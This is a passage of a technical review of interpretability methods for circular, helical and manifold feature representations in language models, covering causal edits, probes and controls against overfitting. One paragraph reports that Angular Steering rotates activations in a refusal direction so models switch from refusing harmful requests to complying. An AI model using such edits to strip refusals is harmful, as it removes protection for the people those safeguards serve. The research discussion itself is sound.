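The models' own mistakes also affect the score. For two days from Thursday, Mistral correctly outputs Saturday, but Llama outputs Tuesday. A perfect edit from Monday to Thursday should therefore make Llama output Tuesday, but the logit difference compares Saturday with Wednesday. Llama misses 11 of the 14 questions that start from Thursday or Friday. Mistral misses every question with a duration of seven days, and 13 of its 18 wrong answers are one day too early. The whole-activation swap is subject to the same mistakes, so it is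 a better standard than the correct answers. A direct measure would be how often the edited model's answer matches the unedited model's answer to the question about the target day.

The probe also has to be fitted at the layer where it is used. A probe fitted at layer 8 of Mistral and used at layer 6 gave an average logit difference of 0.029, so the original and target answers were about equally likely. A plane built from dictionary vectors transferred better across layers.

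### What mean ablation can establish

With everything outside the plane set to its average, the seven edited activations differ only in their two coordinates in the plane. If the model's answers follow the target day, those two coordinates are enough to specify the day for later layers.

A successful circle edit does not show that the model relies on the circle in normal runs. A network might store the day twice, once on the circle and once as seven separate directions, one for each day, and mostly use the seven directions. The edit would set those directions to their average, leaving the circle as the only signal about the day. If later layers can use the circle at all, the edit would work, and the circle would look like the network's main representation. Engels and colleagues chose mean ablation because models can have backup circuits, whose information might otherwise interfere with the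 edit. That makes sense for testing whether the circle can carry information about the day, but it removes the evidence about whether anything else does.

An experimenter could test whether the circle is necessary by doing the reverse, setting the plane to its average and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model still answered correctly, the circle would not be necessary. The experimenter could also write the new day in the plane and leave everything else unchanged, as distributed alignment search does. If the answer then stayed at Wednesday, some other part of the activation would be overriding the circle. The relatively weak results of the five-component swap suggest that this might happen, though they could also mean that the swap missed part of the circle.

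Whether the two numbers are sufficient also depends on the prompts. The average activation keeps whatever all 49 prompts have in common, including signs that the text is a calculation about days. The same two numbers might not work if they were added to an average over ordinary sentences.

### Sweeping the radius and the angle

The edits so far wrote only points on the circle. To see which property of a point matters, Engels and colleagues replaced $\text{circle}(\alpha')$ with $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$ and tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 with 100 angles each. They did this at layer 5 of Mistral, for durations of two to five days, and recorded which weekday got the highest logit at each point.

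The results indicated that Mistral uses the angle to determine the starting day. This test is more informative than the seven-day test because the angle still predicted the answer even though no prompt produces most of the points tested. In the seven-day test, a model could respond correctly even if the seven trained points were unrelated codes for it, with no particular role for angle or distance. At radius 0 the angle has no effect, because every angle gives the same point.

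The radius may encode intensity. When Engels and colleagues first found circles among dictionary vectors, the direction of greatest variation lay outside the circle's plane. This direction seemed to represent intensity, which also appeared in the plane as the radius. They suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone, with a more intense weekday further along it and on a wider circle. The sweep changed the radius while holding the intensity direction at its average, which moves the activation off the cone. It also recorded only which weekday scored highest, so even if changing the radius did not affect that result, the radius could still carry information in normal runs.

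### Angles between the days

Because the edit accepts any angle, one could write a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, but such a point may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral's activations for days preceded by phrases like "very early" and "very late", and found that early times shifted the activations towards the previous day and late times shifted them towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously, but did not test it with an intervention.

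Gupta and colleagues measured how far a clock time moves a day's activation around the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 clock times. The shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, but none exceeded 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between clock times.

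They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" along the ring towards the next or previous day. This barely changed the predicted hour. Moving the activation the same distance along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lay outside the ring shifted the prediction by one to two hours. So the model stores time of day at that token and uses it, but doesn't encode it in the angle.

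The angle behaved more like a variable with seven discrete values than a continuous one. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. These stable regions also extended radially outwards from each day, which fits Mistral's tolerance of different radii in the sweep. In about 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations clustered at the seven days, with none in the gaps between them.

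In Mistral's dictionary vectors, however, Engels and colleagues found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one of "winter" between December and January. Excerpts that end in the name of a weekday could not have revealed the "weekend" representation. Some intermediate angles may therefore have a meaning, but an experimenter has to demonstrate it for each one. Until then, a successful edit between the seven days supports the claim that the model has a seven-valued variable arranged in a circle, but not that the variable is continuous.

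### Turning, setting and overwriting

The circle edit replaces the whole activation, while other edits change only its component in the plane. These other edits differ in how they change the existing angle and radius. Let $B$ be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, and let $c$ be the circle's centre, such as the mean activation. An activation $h$ has position $u = B^{\top}(h - c)$ in the plane and radius $\|u\|$.

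Turning moves the activation around the centre by a fixed angle $\varphi$:

$$h' = h + B(R_\varphi - I)u, \qquad R_\varphi = \begin{bmatrix}\cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi\end{bmatrix}$$

Setting the angle moves it to a chosen angle $\theta$ but keeps its radius:

$$h' = h - Bu + \|u\|\,B\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

Overwriting replaces both, using a radius $\rho$ that the experimenter chooses:

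$$h' = h - Bu + \rho\,B\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

Turning is a linear function of the activation, plus a constant if the centre is not at zero. Overwriting is also linear plus a constant, because it deletes the position in the plane and adds the same vector every time. Only setting the angle is nonlinear, because it depends on the radius, which is the length of $u$. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sum to zero, and a linear edit centred at zero would keep their sum at zero. Setting both to Thursday's angle moves them to the same point, so their sum is twice that point.

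Suppose the activation is at (0.79, 0.14). This is a slightly weak Monday, with a radius of 0.8 and an angle of 10 degrees instead of zero. The three edits put it in different places:

| Edit | Starting from (0.79, 0.14) | Starting from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by 154.3° | (−0.77, 0.22) | (0, 0) |
| Set the angle to 154.3° | (−0.72, 0.35) | (0, 0) |
| Overwrite with radius 1 | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, 0.43) |

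Turning keeps the 10-degree error and everything else that distinguishes this Monday from other Mondays, and it can be reversed by turning back. It cannot send every day to Thursday, because the same turn that takes Monday to Thursday takes Tuesday to Friday. This makes turning a good test of a rule. If the angle represents the day, one turn of 154.3 degrees should add three days to the answer for all seven starting days, and the experimenter doesn't need a label for the starting day.

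Setting the angle to Thursday's moves every day to Thursday and discards any information the original angle held. It keeps the radius, so it is the natural choice if the radius represents intensity and the hypothesis concerns only the day. Overwriting the whole point discards the intensity too. An experimenter who copies the point from another run must use both that run's angle and its radius.

The last column matters when the feature may be absent. At a word unrelated to weekdays, the activation might be at the centre of the circle, where turning and setting have no effect because the radius stays zero. If the activation is only near the centre, turning and setting write a weak Thursday. Overwriting writes a full-strength Thursday whether or not the network had stored a weekday there. A successful overwrite therefore shows that later layers can read a weekday from that place, but not that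 the network normally stores one there.

### What keeps the class tight

For each edit, the procedure of Engels and colleagues requires choosing only the angle, which could take just seven values in the main experiment. The procedure sets its other parameters once for the whole experiment. Choosing five directions in 4,096 dimensions takes 20,455 numbers, the average takes 4,096, and the probe takes ten. All of these come from activations and labels, not from how the model responds to edits. Distributed alignment search needs only 8,188 numbers for a plane, but it fits all of them to intervention outcomes.

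Reducing the activations to five components also helps restrict the class. With only 49 weekday prompts, a linear probe on all 4,096 activation values could almost certainly fit any labels perfectly, including randomly shuffled ones. Engels and colleagues say they reduced the activations to avoid overfitting.

Five components may still be too many for weekdays. The seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions around their average. If they span all six and the probe can use them all, it can place the days on the circle in any order, for example with Monday between Thursday and Sunday. A probe with five components has only one dimension fewer. Using five components probably restricts the probe more than this difference suggests, because some of them reflect the duration and not the day. The restriction is even stronger for months, whose twelve centroids can span eleven dimensions.

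This suggests a simple control, which is to shuffle the order of the days, refit the probe to the shuffled circle and repeat the edits. If the edits work as well as before, the five components encode the day, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the model uses the calendar order around the circle. Fitting the probe without one of the durations and testing on that duration would check for a different kind of overfitting, to the particular prompts.

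### How the class loosens

The same edit is weaker evidence if the experimenter tries many layers, component counts or radii and reports the best result, or trains the plane on intervention outcomes.

Allowing rotations in more than two dimensions also makes the class of interventions less restrictive. A rotation in $k$ dimensions has $k(k-1)/2$ parameters, which is one for a plane, ten for five dimensions, and about 8.39 million for the full 4,096. In the full space, a rotation can take any activation to any other with the same norm (length) by turning it within the plane that contains both vectors.

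If the experimenter can pick a new rotation for every edit, the class can write any activation of the right length, including one copied from a run that already gives the desired answer. Success would therefore not be evidence that the feature is circular. Engels and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where they consider defining a representation by whether swaps within a subspace always work. The whole activation space passes that test trivially, so they also require the subspace to have as few dimensions as possible.

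Using one rotation for all edits is far more restrictive than choosing a different one for each edit, because a rotation preserves the distances between activations. If the activations for Monday and Tuesday are close together, no single rotation can send them to two states that are far apart. A report that an edit "only rotates" activations therefore needs to state how many dimensions the rotation acts in and whether it was the same for every input.

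Keeping the norm fixed does not restrict the class much either. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, note that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention and MLP block. The original length still affects how strongly later blocks can change the activation, but what the blocks compute depends mostly on its direction, and a full rotation can turn it to any other direction.

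### Rotation as a way to steer behaviour

Researchers also rotate activations in order to steer a model, that is, to change its behaviour and not to test what it computes. In Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen use one fixed plane for all inputs and layers. To control refusals, they subtract the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones at many points in the network, and take the difference most similar to the others as the first axis. The second axis is the main direction in which these differences vary across layers. The edit sets the angle in this plane and leaves the in-plane radius and everything outside the plane unchanged. As the angle went round the full circle, the models moved from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again, while a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026)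 instead uses a different plane for each activation, the one containing that activation and a fixed "truthful" direction $\mu$, which is the normalised difference between average activations on correct and incorrect answers. If $\hat{h}$ is the activation scaled to length 1 and $\theta$ is its angle to $\mu$, the new direction is

$$\hat{h}' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat{h} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu$$

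with the original norm restored afterwards. Only the norm is fixed here, and at $t = 1$ every activation ends up pointing along $\mu$, with all other information gone. In practice $t$ depends on how far the activation already leans towards the untruthful side. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38% to 53%. Neither method requires the feature to be circular. Refusal is not a cyclic quantity like the day of the week, and neither experiment predicts a particular answer for each angle, so good steering results are not evidence that a model represents anything as an angle.

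Steering research does provide some evidence about whether an edit should preserve length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven language models on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Probes that saw only the direction of an activation did about as well as probes that saw all of it, and probes that saw only its norm were near chance. They then separated the two in an edit,

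$$h' = \beta\,\|h\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

where $s$ is the concept's direction, $v$ is the direction of the rest of the activation, $\gamma$ sets how closely the result aligns with the concept, and $\beta$ scales the norm. At the strongest setting, $\gamma = 0.7$, making the norm 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the concept itself hardly changed. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a strong edit at the original length squeezes out other information the model needs.

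These concepts all had two opposite poles, and the finding that norm carries little information about them may not hold for other features. But it means that an edit in the right direction can still fail because of its length. If an experimenter sets the angle of a circular feature and sees no effect, they could repeat the edit at a few radii, fixed in advance, before concluding that the model does not use the circle.

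## Helices: several circles at once and the number of frequencies

One circle is enough for weekdays because they repeat with a single period. Numbers repeat with several periods at once, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and parity every 2. They also differ in size, so 12 is closer to 15 than to 22, even though 12 and 22 end in the same digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that language models store all of this on one curve, called a generalized helix, which combines several circles with a straight line.

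The three models tested are open and have six to eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums $a+b$ with both numbers between 0 and 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

### Fitting the curve

A helix with periods $T_1, \dots, T_k$ models the activation at the token for $a$ as

$$h_a \approx c_0 + C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

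Each column of $C$ is the direction in activation space for one function in $B(a)$. The published formula omits the constant $c_0$, but the fitting procedure supplies one by subtracting the mean activation and later adding it back. With one period, the curve is shaped like an ordinary corkscrew.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To choose them, they ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and took a Fourier transform of the activations, which measures how strongly the activations vary at each period. The transform had peaks at 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because it also had a large magnitude and because our number system is decimal.

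To fit $C$, they reduced the activations at the token for $a$ to 100 principal components, found the coefficients by linear regression, and reversed the reduction. The reduction probably loses nothing, because $a$ comes before $b$ in the prompt and so the activation at $a$ is the same for every $b$. That leaves 100 different activations per layer, which span at most 99 dimensions around their mean.

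A helix with four periods has nine functions, which are a sine and a cosine for each period plus a linear term. The sine with period 2 is $\sin(\pi a)$, which is zero for every whole number $a$, so only eight of the functions vary. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also note this zero in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*.

### Patching the fitted curve into a run

Suppose the model is working on 17 + 45. The edit replaces the activation at "17" with the point on the fitted curve for 32, and the score is how much this raises the logit of 77. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the score over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. For GPT-J, the best layer for each kind of edit gave these results:

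| What the edit writes | Increase in the target's logit |
|---|---|
| The whole activation from a run with the target number | 8.34 |
| Helix with four periods | 7.21 |
| The same four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. It also had a larger effect than the nine principal components, even though those capture as much of the variation between activations as any nine directions can. So the helix must have kept more of the information that matters for addition.

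Kantamneni and Tegmark did not patch in a straight line alone, although the polynomial includes a linear term. They separately tested whether a line is precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, added pairs of points along it, and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

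Most of the patching evidence supports the circles rather than the line that turns them into a helix, since removing the line made the result only 0.38 worse. The period-100 circle may have partly compensated for the missing line. It goes round only once between 0 and 99, so its sine is correlated with the line over that range, at about −0.78. Because they cover only one turn, the numbers 0 to 99 are also not enough to show that anything repeats every 100.

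The helix also seems to be necessary for addition in GPT-J. Removing its directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. The helix was an incomplete description for some other tasks. The nine principal components did better than the helix on integer division by 5 (5.24 against 4.55), multiplication by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and solving $x - a = 0$ (4.77 against 4.56).

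Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add by rotating the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues had found a similar algorithm, which used five frequencies, in a small transformer trained on modular addition (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Nobody has isolated the trigonometric step itself in the larger models, and the $a+b$ helix fitted Llama less well than the other two models.

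### How many frequencies fit anything

A helix becomes trivial if it has too many periods for the number of values it has to fit. Seven weekday centroids $h_0, \dots, h_6$ can be anywhere in activation space, and this formula will still reproduce them exactly:

$$h_d = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big(p_k \cos\tfrac{2\pi k d}{7} + q_k \sin\tfrac{2\pi k d}{7}\Big)$$

The constant and three sine-cosine pairs make seven independent functions, so they can fit any centroids for the seven values of $d$ exactly. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the days lie on a circle. With only one pair, the fit is exact only if the seven centroids lie in calendar order around a circle or an ellipse, and they may well not.

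The same counting works for any number of values. If the number is even, there is also a function that alternates between +1 and −1, which is the period-2 cosine. The matching sine is zero at every value, so it is left out. The last column below gives the share of the variation between centroids that the smaller fit would capture on average if the centroids were random points.

| Values | Functions that fit anything | Smaller fit | Share captured by chance |
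|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weekdays | Constant, 3 pairs | 1 pair | 2 of 6 dimensions, 33% |
| 12 months | Constant, 5 pairs, alternating | 1 pair | 2 of 11, 18% |
| Numbers 0 to 99 | Constant, 49 pairs, alternating | Four-period helix | 8 of 99, 8% |

Counting parameters would be misleading here too, because the trivial weekday fit has fewer coefficients than the helix with its constant (28,672 versus 36,864 in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations).

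A complete set of frequencies also makes the edit trivial. The fit reproduces every centroid, so writing a point on the "curve" just copies in the average activation for the target number. In GPT-J this edit would score 8.34 at the token for $a$, like the whole-activation patch, even if the fit used the numbers in a random order. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried a random order with their helix and found that the edit no longer had a causal effect, so their eight functions were too few to fit an arbitrary ordering.

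Any quantity that depends only on the last digit can be written with the periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, however irregularly the ten digits are arranged. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports peaks near these five periods in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on multiplication. These peaks show that the last digit matters, but they don't show that the digits lie on a circle.

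The helix leaves out periods 3.3 and 2.5, so it covers five of the nine dimensions that ten digits can span. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used the same five functions and a constant to reconstruct how a small multiplication network stores digits. Such a fit would explain 56% of the variation even in random points. Their finding that the even digits form one regular pentagon and the odd digits another in the first three principal components is better evidence because it is more specific. That arrangement requires only the alternating function and one sine-cosine pair.

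### Choosing the periods

Periods fixed in advance give the strongest evidence, because they cannot be adjusted to fit the activations. The task can suggest them, such as 7 for weekdays and 12 for months, but a model may solve the task another way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The month lies on a circle at its own token, but at the last token in layer 18, where the model adds, the periods are 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. An edit with period 12 would probably fail there, even though the model has information about the month.

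To test this, Feucht and colleagues fitted directions for each period on plain addition prompts and used them to write a new sum into questions about months, weekdays and hours. The edit set the angle in each plane to match the new sum, and on average the answers changed accordingly. This is good evidence for shared periods because the directions came from a different task. Directions fitted to the seven weekday centroids would have been weaker evidence, because periods 2, 5 and 10 plus a constant give six functions to fit only seven values.

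Other parts of the experiment were less strict. The periods chosen for each task depended on overlap with subspaces from distributed alignment search, and so indirectly on intervention outcomes. For weekdays, the researchers numbered Saturday as 0 because that gave the most consistent results. The edit also had to enlarge each radius tenfold, and it worked much better on some prompts than on others.

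A task can also suggest the wrong order for the values. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers trained on modular multiplication appeared to use all frequencies equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports only four to seven key frequencies once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for instance, the order would be 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the successive powers of 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, so multiplication becomes a rotation. The algebra fixes this order in advance, whereas an experimenter free to choose an order after seeing the activations would have 360 ways to arrange seven values around a circle.

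Choosing the periods from a spectrum of the activations gives weaker evidence, because it selects periods that already fit well and so makes the chance shares in the table too low. It helps to find the periods in one model and test them in another, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they applied GPT-J's periods to Pythia and Llama. Spectra can also be sensitive to how many numbers are analysed. In GPT-J, the peak at period 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers instead of 360, probably because 361 is not divisible by 2.

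Even a robust peak may not be useful. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear classifier could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, because numbers with the same last digit differed too much in other respects. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work.

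The weakest way to choose the periods is to pick those that make the edit work best. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for helices with one, two or three periods, using the combination with the best patching score. Their four-period result avoids this selection because only one combination of four periods was available.

### Holding out numbers

Leaving some values of $a$ out of the fit tests whether the activations follow the formula or the fit has merely memorised them. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the values and patched in the points it predicted for the other 20%. The helix still did better than the principal components. A complete set of 100 functions could pass this test only by luck, because 80 values do not determine 100 coefficients and so leave the predictions for the other 20 unconstrained.

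The choice of missing numbers determines what the test covers. If 43 is missing but 33 and 53 are present, the fit already includes numbers at the same position on the period-10 circle. Leaving out every number that ends in 3 is a harder test. Periods 2, 5 and 10 and a constant give six functions, so the other nine digits determine where numbers ending in 3 should go. They would not if the fit used all ten independent functions of the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark left out the numbers ending in 3, but only for a helix with the single period 100, and without patching. The missing numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

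Leaving out a whole range, such as 40 to 59, would instead test the line and the period-100 circle. Predictions for numbers above 99 would probably fail in GPT-J, because its first principal component jumps at 100. For weekdays, a fit with one sine-cosine pair and a constant can predict a missing day from the other six, but a fit with seven functions cannot. If the formula itself is in doubt, an experimenter could fit a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and hold out values in the same way.

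In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers built from sine waves to identify numbers from their embeddings. In six models, accuracy on held-out numbers was usually over 90%. This supports the general sinusoidal form, but not the helix's four periods in particular. The number embeddings of different models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies.

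### Models and tasks where the edit fails

The helix works less well in the newer Gemma 4 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that controls the answer to an arithmetic question, then kept only the 11 directions closest to the Fourier planes. These directions recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Writing a number directly into the Fourier planes made it the top prediction in 52% of edits in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is chance level.

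Tokenization may explain part of the difference, since Gemma splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has one token for each number up to 999. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models process simple arithmetic digit by digit, with a separate circuit for each position. This overlaps with the helix account, since a period-10 circle encodes the last digit.

Todd and colleagues tried to improve a model by making its circles more regular. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of their month questions, which involved durations of up to 95 months. Fine-tuning doubled the accuracy and made the circles for the month and the duration more regular. But when they copied the positions on those circles from the fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than when they copied a random subspace. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16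 directions in which the two models differed most.

The original model may still use the circles. Feucht and colleagues found that it often computes the right sum and then fails to convert it to the right month, and tidier inputs would not fix that mistake. Todd and colleagues got a similar result for a one-period helix that represents the number of characters in a line of text. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation in its three-dimensional subspace, and removing the main directions that carry the count made the model much worse at placing line breaks. But copying in a more regular version reduced the average error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9.

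## Curved manifolds fitted to activations

A helix can only take the shapes its formula allows. When the right formula is unknown, an experimenter can instead fit a smooth curve through the centroids of the activations for each value of a feature, then edit activations by moving them along the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared it with moving activations in a straight line between centroids.

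The weekday curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted describes the answer day, while the circle that Engels and colleagues edited held the starting day, at the token that names it. Wurgaft and colleagues edited activations at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", at layer 28 of 32, where the model has largely worked out its answer. Their edits therefore test how the model represents an answer, not how it calculates one, which they list as a limitation.

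### Fitting the curve and moving along it

For each of the 49 weekday questions, the experimenter records the activation at the last token and uses principal component analysis to reduce it from 4,096 numbers to 64 coordinates. Seven of the questions have the answer Wednesday, and the average of their coordinates is the Wednesday centroid.

A cubic spline then joins the centroids, passing exactly through each one. It consists of cubic polynomials, one for each gap between neighbouring centroids, which meet with the same slope and curvature. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and an open curve for letters and ages. Every point on it has a coordinate $u$. For weekdays and months, a centroid's coordinate is its angle in the plane of the first two principal components. For letters and ages, it is the value's place in the sequence.

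Let $c_a$ and $c_b$ be the centroids of the first and last answers, $u_a$ and $u_b$ their coordinates, and $s$ the function that turns a coordinate into a point on the curve. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)\,c_a + t\,c_b \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\big)$$

Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two centroids, while each point on the curve is found by averaging only their coordinates and then taking the matching point. If the days are evenly spaced, the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the Tuesday centroid at $t = 1/3$ and the Wednesday centroid at $t = 2/3$, whereas the line generally misses both.

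To write a point on the curve into an activation $h$, the edit replaces its 64 coordinates and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h + W^{\top}\big(\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) - W(h - \bar{h})\big)$$

Here $W$ is the 64-by-4,096 matrix of principal directions and $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. For the straight line, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation, so their comparison changes both the path and how much of the activation is replaced. The second change may account for part of the difference between the paths for months and ages. It should not matter for weekdays if the fit used only the 49 questions, because 49 activations differ from their mean in at most 48 dimensions, and the 64 coordinates would include all of them.

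The curve has no place for an activation that does not lie on it. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point this out, and also note that the experimenter has to supply the labels, the order of the centroids and a decision about whether the curve closes. They propose learning the geometry with an autoencoder instead. A simpler remedy is to shift the activation, as Gupta and colleagues do:

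$$h' = h + s(u') - s(u)$$

In this formula $u$ is the coordinate of the prompt's own day, $u'$ is the target, and $s$ gives points in the full activation space. The shift keeps everything else that distinguishes the activation from its centroid. This matters in ordinary text, where Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding words move all seven weekday activations together. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the typical scatter of activations for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Replacing an activation with a point on a curve fitted to one kind of sentence could easily put it in the wrong place for another kind.

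### How the answers change along each path

For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote 50 points along each path into the model's activations on 16 prompts and averaged the output probabilities. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of some lines, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

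To measure how normal these outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's unedited outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one per day and one for everything else. They averaged the outputs for each correct answer, took square roots and joined the results with a spline. (The square roots of a list of probabilities always form a vector of length 1, so this curve lies on a sphere.) The distance between an output $p$ and a point $q$ on the output curve is

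$$D(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

This is zero when the two are identical. The output energy of a path is the sum of the distances from each of its 50 points to the nearest point on the output curve.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the line | Typical overlap with normal outputs, curve | Typical overlap, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
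| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The last two columns divide the energy by 50 and undo the logarithm, so 100% would mean a perfect match. The curve reduces the energy by a factor of 2.8 on average, but for weekdays and months both paths stay close to normal outputs most of the time. The line probably departs from them mostly in the middle, since both paths are close to the same centroid near each end.

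The measure also favours the curve by construction. It counts an output split between Monday and Tuesday as normal, because the output curve runs between those two days, and an output split between Monday and Thursday as abnormal. The model might produce neither split in a normal run. The rise in unrelated tokens does not depend on the output curve, so it is better evidence that the remaining layers handle points in the middle of a straight line badly.

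### Why a straight line skips days

An ideal circle shows that the line's path through the inside of the circle explains only part of the jumps. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, or (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), at an angle of 77.1 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The arc's midpoint has the same angle, so the two midpoints differ only in radius, which is 0.22 for the line and 1 for the arc.

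Now suppose the later layers score each day by how far the activation points in that day's direction. An activation at radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ then gives day $d$, at angle $\theta_d$, a logit of $\kappa r \cos(\theta - \theta_d)$. With $\kappa = 8$, an activation exactly at Monday gives Monday 91% of the probability among the seven days. The midpoints give these probabilities:

| Point written | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
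|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the arc | 0.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Midpoint of the line | 11% | 36% | 36% | 11% |
| Midpoint of the line, if each day also has its own direction | 47% | 3% | 3% | 47% |

In the second row, the line flattens the output but keeps the days in order. Monday is the most probable day for the first 36% of the way, followed by Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The highest weekday logit also falls from 8 to 1.6, which could let unrelated tokens become more probable than any weekday. A small radius can therefore explain the unrelated tokens but not a jump from Monday to Thursday.

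The output can jump from Monday to Thursday only if something besides the circle favours those two days. This could be the part of each centroid that lies outside the circle's plane, since seven centroids can span six dimensions and the circle occupies only two. If each day also has its own direction, perpendicular to the plane and to the other days' directions, the midpoint contains half of Monday's direction, half of Thursday's, and none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's. Monday and Thursday then have the highest logits at the midpoint if a day's own direction adds more than about 30% as much to its logit as the circle does. The third row of the table assumes that the two add equally.

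Nonlinear processing in the last few layers could also explain the jumps. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could move along the straight line only within the circle's plane and hold the other coordinates at their average. If the days then came out in order, the jumps would have come from outside the plane. This outcome is plausible because, in the radius sweep by Engels and colleagues, the angle determined the day in Mistral at many different radii, though in a much earlier layer.

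### What fitting to activations rules out

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their method partly answers Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a manifold fitted to normal activations helps rule out degenerate alignment maps. The parameter count partly supports this. Seven centroids with 64 coordinates each make 448 numbers, and choosing 64 directions out of 4,096 takes another 258,048. All of these come from activations and labels, not from intervention outcomes. Once the experimenter has picked the two endpoints, the only free parameter in each edit is $t$. The procedure could not produce a lookup table like the one for the XOR algorithm, which needs to assign an outcome to every mixture.

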